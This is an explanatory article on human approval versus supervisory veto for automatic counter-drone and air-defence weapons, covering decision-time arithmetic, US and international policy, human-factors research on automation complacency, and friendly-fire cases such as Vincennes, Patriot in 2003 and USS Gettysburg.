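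A February 1991 incident shows the kind of mistake to expect. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal that produce false radar echoes, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The chaff met the gun's firing criteria, but nobody aboard the Jarrett had chosen it as a target.

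The US Army later put Phalanx on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. A shell falling at 200 metres per second crosses 1,500 metres in 7.5 seconds. The land version fires rounds that explode in the air if they miss, so that fewer fall on people nearby.

Vehicle active protection leaves even less time. In systems such as Israel's Trophy, radar on a tank detects an incoming rocket, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher destroys it a short distance away. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away, averaging 200 metres per second, arrives in half a second. A person needs about half of that time just to press a button when a light comes on. The crew can decide only whether to have the system switched on, for example when friendly infantry are walking beside the tank.

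Rockets, shells and missiles are easier to recognise automatically than most drones. Nothing harmless flies at a tank at 200 metres per second, and no aircraft follows a mortar shell's arc, so speed and path alone are strong evidence of a threat. An FPV drone at 35 metres per second, however, moves much like a bird or a friendly quadcopter. The long record of automatic close-in weapons therefore supports automatic fire at very fast objects more than at small drones, even where the time available is equally short.

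### Changing mode as a drone approaches

A crew doesn't have to choose one arrangement for the whole approach. A turret can wait for approval while the drone is far away and fire by default once waiting would cost it a shot. The distance at which it should switch follows from the formula for free decision time:

switch distance = Re + v × (m + f)

As before, Re is the effective range, v is the drone's speed, m is the machine time and f is the rounds' flight time. A commander who is more concerned about wrong shots than about lost chances to fire can delay the switch, but not past the maximum decision time.

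| Illustrative case | Switch that loses no shots | Latest useful switch |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | At 1,750 m, after 65 s | At 550 m, after 89 s |
| Jet drone | At 2,250 m, after 18 s | At 1,250 m, after 25 s |
| FPV drone seen early | At 345 m, after 5 s | At 105 m, after 13 s |
| FPV drone seen late | Already past when first seen | At 118 m, after 0.9 s |

The right distance depends on the target's speed, so a single fixed line around the gun would be a poor rule. A line at 2,250 metres, chosen for jets, would take ten seconds of free decision time away from an operator watching a propeller drone, for no benefit. Software that calculates the time left for each track avoids this.

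The last two rows describe the same turret under the same rule. When an FPV drone appears at 500 metres, the operator has five seconds to approve a shot, and the turret does not fire during that time unless she does. When a drone appears at 150 metres, the turret is already in default-fire mode, so it begins to aim at once and fires unless she stops it. With one second of machine time, she has about a second to do so. A manufacturer can truthfully say that such a turret requests human approval, even though it never does so for drones seen late.

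An operator may also be silent because they are watching and content, busy with another drone, or looking at a frozen screen. A designer can let the turret switch only if the operator has acknowledged the alert, which shows that the console works and somebody is there. But then the turret won't defend a crew whose console has failed, unless the commander has also authorised automatic fire for that situation.

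### What the American directive requires

American policy permits all five arrangements, though some require more paperwork than others. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". According to Noah Tan's article in Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances. The factors Tan lists include the time available to engage, the weapon's function, its surroundings and the ways it might fail. A time budget is therefore only one factor in deciding how much human judgement is appropriate.

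An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive makes an exception that fits many counter-drone guns. A weapon can skip this review if operators supervise it and it selects and engages "materiel targets" (objects rather than people) for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must also protect an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or other platform with people on board. Operators run out of time in a time-critical attack because a drone arrives too fast, and in a saturation attack because too many arrive together. The directive's glossary defines neither term, so there is no fixed threshold in seconds or number of drones.

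A separate exception covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets. It does not require the attack to be time-critical.

A supervised turret defending an occupied base would qualify for an exception, and it can stand outside the base if it belongs to a networked defence. A turret guarding an unattended ammunition store doesn't seem to qualify, since the exception mentions installations with personnel. A gun that nobody can stop doesn't seem to qualify either. The senior officials could still approve either one, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

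A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode counts as autonomous for the review. A turret with an automatic setting therefore needs either the senior review or one of the exceptions, even if its crew plans to approve every shot. Commanders may not later use an exempt weapon outside its exception without going through the review.

A weapon that skips the senior review must still meet the other requirements. It needs a legal review and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the machine will do. It must also finish each engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or require new input from the operator. An order telling the crew to respect these limits is not enough, so a turret with advance authorisation must be able to enforce them itself.

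The word "materiel" in the exception excludes people as targets, but it doesn't expressly exclude objects with people inside, such as helicopters. Preventing a turret from shooting down a helicopter therefore depends on the turret's tests, its operators and the rules of engagement.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended on 3 September 2026. The same memorandum requires a review every year. No revised directive appears to have been published by early November, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Readers can check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version before relying on it.

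The memorandum gives some clues about the update. It requires national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Like the 2023 definition of supervision, this might allow a turret that an operator could stop only after a first mistaken burst. The memorandum also requires a classified annex, so the public may not see every change.

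Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the dangers to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also feared that an enemy could trigger an accident with a hastily introduced weapon to make a host country restrict American use of its bases or airspace. This concern applies directly to air defence abroad, where a turret may fire into airspace that the host country's aircraft also use.

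DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the same letter on what the existing directive protects: weapons that work as intended, stay within geographical limits, allow people to end an engagement and resist manipulation. The same properties make advance authorisation defensible, so a revision that weakened them would affect a turret working within preset limits more than one that waits for a person to press a button.

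Congress may write some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved detailed provisions, while the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would also extend the directive to mission planning. That could eventually matter for counter-drone guns, because if software proposes the sectors and hours in which a turret may fire and a commander merely accepts them, the judgement made in advance may be no more careful than a rushed approval during the attack.

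For now the rules depend mainly on the executive branch. It can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress, as an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal points out.

### Faster approval of equipment

Hegseth signed a separate memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon published it on 2 October. It sets deadlines in days for officials who approve equipment, not for operators who approve shots. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that those officials must now treat delay as an operational risk.

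The official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four obstacles: permission to connect a system to military networks, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. A legal review should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. If an official hasn't answered a request within 30 days, the unit that made it must notify Hegseth's office.

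The announcement explicitly leaves the existing rules for operational use unchanged. A base may therefore receive its turret months earlier, but the operator will still need the same permission to fire it, and getting that permission will take as long as it does now.

The memorandum could affect automatic fire indirectly, because it tells officials to reuse earlier approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, once a system has passed a safety review for a particular use, the services can review it again for that use only if something significant has changed and made it riskier. A turret that passed its review with a human approving each shot arguably has a different use case when it fires by default. Staff at a base that receives such a turret should ask which mode the earlier review covered.

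A corrected version dated 5 November changed little of this. The corrections concern which lawyers coordinate and receive the legal reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

An earlier policy did change the rules for use, but only within the United States. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance signed in December 2025, gives base commanders discretion to act against drones beyond the fence line. It counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat and deliberately avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases. This can shorten the wait for permission, because the decision can be made locally. But a commander who reserves the decision for herself may be asleep or on another call when the drone appears, so the time the operator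 saves depends on the base's procedure.

### Ukraine, Britain and the UN talks

Accounts of Ukraine's turrets conflict on whether an operator has to confirm each shot. Ukraine kept people in the decision when it used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, although the drones could adjust their course, identify targets and attack after losing their radio link. That attack doesn't show what Ukrainian rules permit when a jet drone appears too late for an operator to confirm the shot.

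Britain states more clearly that people can exercise control in advance. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set on how the system operates. Under that policy, a turret confined to a set sector and period could be acceptable even if no one approves each shot. Britain would still have to show that the limits gave people enough control where the turret was used, which is harder beside an airport than in the open sea.

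States have discussed international rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General called for a binding agreement by 2026. The expert group's May 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon roughly as one that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A turret in automatic mode has that ability. The draft calls for human judgement and control that fit the context, though not for human approval of every shot, and lists limits on targets, duration, area and scale as ways to achieve them.

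The draft isn't law, and the group works by consensus, so a single government can block it. Governments could also disagree about whether the word "lethal" covers a gun that fires only at uncrewed aircraft. One could claim that the gun falls outside the text, and another could answer that its rounds kill people just as easily when it selects the wrong target.

### Is judgement in advance enough?

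Defenders of advance judgement can argue that it is often better than judgement at the moment of firing. At midday a commander can check a map of nearby houses and the flight plans of friendly drones, and consult a lawyer, whereas an operator at night may have a few grey pixels and less than a second. Requiring her approval would then add a button press but no real thought, and soldiers could die because of the delay. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and it doesn't require the last human decision to come seconds before a shot. Decades of experience with Phalanx also show that armed forces can use automatic defences without giving up command of them.

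The argument for giving permission to fire in advance is strongest for a ship in empty waters during a missile attack. It weakens as the area gets busier and the permission gets older, because the commander's better information describes the situation when permission was given, which may have changed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, objects that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The software reacts to a general pattern, which a harmless object may also match. In its 2021 recommendations, the ICRC therefore asks states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it wants limits on the kind of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and human supervision that allows timely intervention.

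The campaign group Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force and bans weapons that target people. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* treated Phalanx and its land-based version as precursors of fully autonomous weapons. The group is partly concerned that an army that trusts software to recognise missiles may go on to use similar software on targets that are much harder to judge, and that a person may keep a formal role after they have stopped making a real choice.

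The positions on defence against uncrewed targets are closer than their slogans suggest. The ICRC's recommendations would regulate, but not ban, a gun that shoots only at military drones. Under Human Rights Watch's demand, the gun's acceptability would depend on whether people understood it, could predict what it would do and had limited its use in time and space. Supporters of advance judgement propose many of the same limits. Any demand that someone be able to intervene is hardest to meet for active protection on a tank, because people can intervene only by switching the system off beforehand. In its favour, the system acts for a fraction of a second, within metres of the vehicle, against a weapon already in flight.

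The ICRC still disagrees with Britain and the United States about whether limits on autonomous weapons should be binding, and about firing near civilians. The ICRC suggests using these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Applied strictly, that would permit an automatic turret in an evacuated field but not on a bridge in Kyiv, where defenders have put turrets to protect the city's residents. The British and American approach would let a commander weigh the danger from the rounds against the danger from the drone. A turret on that bridge that waits for an operator to approve each shot largely avoids the dispute, if the operator gets a usable picture early enough.

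## Whether a supervisor can really stop a wrong shot

When a commander lets a turret fire by default, a supervisor usually still watches it and has a stop button. The button prevents a wrong shot only if the supervisor notices that the target is wrong and presses it before the gun fires.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Multiplying those two chances gives the share of wrong shots she stops:

wrong shots stopped = share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors stopped in time

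Suppose a supervisor notices 80 per cent of the turret's errors and presses the button in time to stop half of those. She stops 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the wrong shots. Training her to notice every error would raise that figure to only 50 per cent, while showing her each target early enough to stop every error she notices would raise it to 80 per cent.

A supervisor may be slowest to decide when she most needs to stop the shot, because an object that confuses the software, such as a friendly drone on a route the enemy often uses, is probably hard for a person to judge too. Her speed in ordinary decisions may therefore be a poor guide to her speed in these cases.

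The supervisor also tends to have less time to stop a shot than she would have to approve one. If the turret fires as soon as its rounds can reach the drone at effective range, she has to act before the first round leaves the barrel, which happens at the end of the free decision time plus the machine time. If the turret needs her approval, she can use the whole maximum decision time, although the turret then has time for fewer bursts.

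| Illustrative case | Time to stop the first burst | Time to approve a last burst |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 68 s | 89 s |
| Jet drone | 21 s | 25 s |
| FPV drone seen early | 6 s | 13 s |
| FPV drone seen late | 1 s | 0.9 s |

A fair comparison of the two arrangements gives the same slow operator the same deadline in both. In this example, the software proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are hostile drones and ten are harmless objects. The operator correctly identifies every hostile drone and eight of the harmless objects, but she finishes only half of her decisions in time.

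| Result | Gun fires unless stopped | Gun fires only if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones fired at | 90 | 45 |
| Hostile drones not fired at | 0 | 45 |
| Harmless objects fired at | 6 | 1 |

When she must approve each shot, five of the ten harmless objects are safe because she doesn't answer in time. She rejects four of the others and wrongly approves one. Requiring approval therefore spares five more harmless objects than the veto does, but lets 45 more drones come in without being fired at. By the earlier comparison of harms, the veto is better here unless a wrong hit is more than nine times as bad as an unopposed drone.

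### What a final say contributes

A supervisor can have the final say on every shot and still rarely change the result. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring the supervisor's contribution as *causal responsibility*, the share of the outcome that comes from the person alone. This measure does not cover who had a duty to act or who deserves the blame.

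The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Let Y be the software's label for an object ("target" or "not a target"), and let Z be the result, a shot or no shot. Then:

person's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the result, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the label. The person's share is zero if the label predicts every shot, because no entropy remains, and 100 per cent if the label doesn't help predict the shots at all.

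For example, suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules its "target" labels as often as its "not a target" labels. If she overrules the software on one object in 20, her share is 29 per cent. Her share falls to 8 per cent if she overrules it on one in 100, and to 1 per cent if she overrules it on one in 1,000.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to an imaginary weapon that scans an area, such as a sector of the sky, where one object in five is a real target. The software observes one property of each object, such as its radar echo, and the operator observes another, such as its appearance. Each has a *sensitivity*, a score for how well they can tell targets from other objects. When the software's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her share falls below 20 per cent, and above three times it is close to zero. She can always overrule the software,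 but a rational operator seldom would, because the software is usually right when they disagree.

The operator's share is between 40 and 60 per cent when she and the software have the same high sensitivity, and between 60 and 80 per cent when they have the same low sensitivity, because the software's advice is then too unreliable to help her much. Her share also rises if she and the designers disagree strongly about how bad a wrong shot is, because she then has a reason to reject the software's advice even when the software is more sensitive than she is. In practice, a supervisor is most useful when she has information the software lacks, for instance because a friendly unit has just phoned to announce a returning drone.

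A supervisor with a low share can still be valuable. The one object in 1,000 for which she overrules the software might be an airliner, and the model gives that decision no extra weight. The share also doesn't measure how well she decides, since an operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent.

The model also leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge. They find that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share, because each receives the same information and makes the same choice. That holds only if the person always finishes choosing in time. The slow operator in the table above has the same information in both columns, but the gun fires at six harmless objects in one column and one in the other.

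Other people may still blame her for a result she could hardly change. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory, where an alarm tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alarm is wrong about once in 4,000 times. Checking a tank takes time, so the operator does best to obey every alarm, even when he suspects a mistake, and his causal share is zero. Douer and colleagues then asked people about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility, while a shift supervisor and two managers held him fully responsible. The study asked only five people, but an officer who approves a wrong shot on a reliable system's advice could face the same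 judgement.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

The assumption that a supervisor notices 80 per cent of errors may be generous. In a 1993 experiment on automation and complacency by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 24 participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low.

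In a further experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults that the automation missed. Complacency was therefore mainly a problem for people with other work to do. A turret supervisor who also answers the radio and watches other tracks is in that position. If she noticed a third of the errors and stopped half of those in time, she would prevent about one wrong shot in six.

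People also follow advice that other evidence contradicts. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, those students responded to 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them showed the error.

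The participants were students with brief training, so the percentages don't transfer to a professional gun crew. A professional crew knows more about its equipment, but it has also seen that equipment work correctly many more times.

A person who only watches can also lose track of the situation. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with an automated adviser that later failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the adviser understood their situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. For a supervisor who has to take over during an attack, that delay uses up part of the time budget.

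Some people make the opposite mistake and interfere too much. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to sort simulated factory products, shown as rectangles of different lengths, into intact and defective ones. In one condition the lengths were hard to tell apart, so a student judging alone could expect to be right about 69 per cent of the time, while an automated aid was right 87 per cent of the time. The model's ideal student would have contributed 12 per cent of the outcome, but the real students contributed 46 per cent and did worse than if they had always obeyed the aid. They had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle, so haste doesn't explain the result. A supervisor who behaved this way would stop many correct shots.

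Hobbs and Li write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after a mistake. In one study they cite, a pilot expected that pilots would switch off an automatic collision-avoidance system after a single error. A turret crew might therefore supervise too little until the turret's first wrong shot, and then refuse to use its automatic mode.

### Vincennes and Patriot

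In real shootdowns, a person often approved the wrong shot. The next table includes cases with civilian targets and one unconfirmed Danish case.

| Case | Did a person approve the shot? | What did the damage |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, the captain | Misread data, expectation of an attack |
| Patriot and a British Tornado, March 2003 | Yes, the crew | Wrong label from the software, training, missing identification |
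| Patriot and a US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Apparently not | False missile track, automatic mode |
| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Yes, the captain | Faulty identification equipment, poor joint training |
| Azerbaijan Airlines flight, December 2024 | Not public | Not established in public |
| Borris, Denmark, September 2025 (possible) | Yes, soldiers fired | Poor identification |
| Fort Hancock, Texas, February 2026 | Not public | Missing notice of a friendly flight |
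| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Yes, if a pilot fired | Not published |

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 local time. At 10:24 two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft was a possible threat.

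The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and one reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how they read the data. He also thought the shortage of time had played a significant part. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, so the available time and information allowed a correct decision.

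In the Tornado case, the first mistake was a software error. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies to coded radio signals, had probably failed.

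The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had learned little about recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the airspace. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. Time pressure mattered mainly because the crew believed a missile was coming at their own radar.

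Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist while the battery's launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready in case they needed to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were available. If that account is right, the people involved thought they could still decide whether to fire, but their last chance to prevent the shot had been to keep the launchers on standby.

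A US Defense Science Board task force on Patriot reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. The task force called for more human oversight, better identification and better communication between batteries. The Tornado's loss is evidence for all three recommendations, since a person oversaw that shot but had nothing to check the label against.

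### Recent friendly fire

The best-documented recent case involves USS Gettysburg, an American cruiser in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT (22 December local time, the date the U.S. Navy uses), it fired two missiles about a minute apart at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's two crew members ejected. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

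Gettysburg's captain decided to fire after his crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had launched earlier that night. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement.

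A missing signal can be as dangerous as a wrong one. If a crew expects friendly aircraft to identify themselves and the identification equipment fails without warning, every friendly aircraft looks suspicious.

The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A Navy statement quoted by Janes lists among the causes too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators judged the captain's decision imprudent given the information he had. The Navy relieved him of command the following month.

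The case also gives a rare measurement of how long a veto can take. At 11:25 p.m., a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, an officer who could have ordered a halt, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls for a ceasefire. The radio call was about as clear as a warning can be, but an order to stop five minutes later would have come far too late for the second missile.

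Four days later, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles aimed at drones had exploded close to the jet. It is not publicly known how the air defence crew classified the aircraft or who approved the shots.

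On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that all six crew members survived and attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean a missile battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot probably made the mistake, and the case is poor evidence about automated batteries. No final findings appear to be public.

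In February 2026, the American military used a laser to destroy a small US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies involved called the drone "seemingly threatening". The border agency hadn't told the military that it was flying there, according to DroneXL (2026). Even with unlimited time to look at the drone, an operator might not have known whose it was.

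Two weeks earlier, border officers had fired a borrowed Army laser at an object they thought was a smugglers' drone. Several reports said the object was a party balloon, although the Associated Press's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the shot did not hit a target. None of these reports explains how the operators approved either shot.

The Danish case involved no automatic weapon. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris range fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. The army first said they had fired at an object 150 to 200 metres up, about ten minutes after a passenger jet had passed at 2,800 metres. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the army conceded in a revised report that the soldiers had fired earlier than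 it had stated and may have done so as the jet passed.

An airliner with a 36-metre wingspan at 2,800 metres looks as wide as a drone about 2.3 metres wide at 175 metres, if both are at the same angle above the horizon. Without a distance measurement, a soldier who sees only lights at night can't easily tell the two apart.

### Has automation already hollowed out human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems and their accidents, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that automation has left human operators with a minimal role. As targets became faster, militaries automated more of the work of detecting, tracking and ranking them. Operators now see mostly the software's conclusions, have seconds to question them and often don't know how the software reached them. Bode and Watts think that armed forces have come to accept this role as normal, and that it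 lowers the standard for what counts as human control of other weapons.

Bode and Watts's argument applies to approval as well as to a veto. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that an American delegation made a similar point in UN talks. The delegation said that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike exercises little judgement. But it drew a different conclusion from Bode and Watts, arguing that people can also exercise judgement through the way they design and use automation.

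John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, puts more of the blame on training. He argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army automated the system without preparing crews for the different job of supervising it. Drills taught them to carry out procedures quickly, but they needed enough expertise to recognise when the software might be wrong.

Defenders of these systems can point to long service in limited roles, including four decades of Phalanx on ships. On the Patriot accidents, they can cite the Defense Science Board, which noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, among up to 60 Patriot units. With friendly aircraft in view so often, even a very rare fault could cause an accident. Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended.

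The two friendly aircraft shot down were a tiny share of all friendly flights, but 18 per cent of the eleven targets engaged, the other nine being missiles. The first rate matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery, but a supervisor deciding whether to believe a proposed target should consider the second.

It is also hard to judge how safe naval guns are from their years in service, because navies don't appear to publish how many hours the guns have spent in automatic mode with friendly aircraft nearby. A system that is usually off, or is used far from friendly aircraft, can go decades without an accident even if its error rate is high.

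Not all the accidents support the critics. On the Vincennes, people got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the automated system had it right. On the Gettysburg, a captain made the decision himself. Reducing automation would not obviously have saved either aircraft. The two Patriot cases support Bode and Watts better, because in each a crew either believed a false label or had no chance to question one.

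Software can also check people. Hobbs and Li describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes control when the pilot is about to hit the ground and has saved 13 pilots. A similar lockout could stop a gun from firing at an aircraft that sends a valid friendly or civilian identification signal. It would act faster than any supervisor, and Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian code. But an enemy might copy such a code, and on the Gettysburg the identification equipment had failed.

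### How to test a supervised turret

A crew can test how well its supervisor can stop wrong shots by feeding wrong targets into the system during realistic exercises, with the gun unable to fire. For each target, the crew should log when it appears on the supervisor's screen, when she first expresses doubt, when she presses the stop button and when the gun would have fired.

Those times distinguish errors she missed from errors she noticed but tried to stop too late. If she voices doubt after six seconds and presses the button after nine, but the gun would have fired after eight, she noticed the error but pressed the button one second too late. Displaying targets slightly earlier might fix that. If she says nothing until after the shot, an earlier display alone may not help. The crew also has to measure how long the gun takes to stop after she presses the button, because rounds already in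 the air can't be recalled.

The wrong targets should resemble those in past accidents. They could include a friendly drone on an enemy route, an airliner at an unexpected height, and a false track with no real object behind it. In some runs, the testers should switch off the identification equipment without telling the supervisor, to see whether she notices in time to stop a wrong shot.

Wrong targets also have to be rare in any test of the supervisor. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. A test in which every third target is wrong will therefore make the supervisor look more alert than she would be on an ordinary night.

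The testers should repeat the exercise with slow and fast drones, with one track and with many, and early and late in long watches. An average over these conditions could hide a supervisor who stops nearly every wrong shot at a propeller drone but none at an FPV drone seen late. They should also separately count the hostile drones she wrongly spares.

A handful of trials isn't enough to measure how often a supervisor stops a wrong shot. If she stops 20 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. A supervisor who stops all of the first 20 could still be missing one in eight. At one wrong target per 12-hour watch, a post that operates around the clock needs 25 days to collect 50 results, and longer if each supervisor is to have a separate figure.
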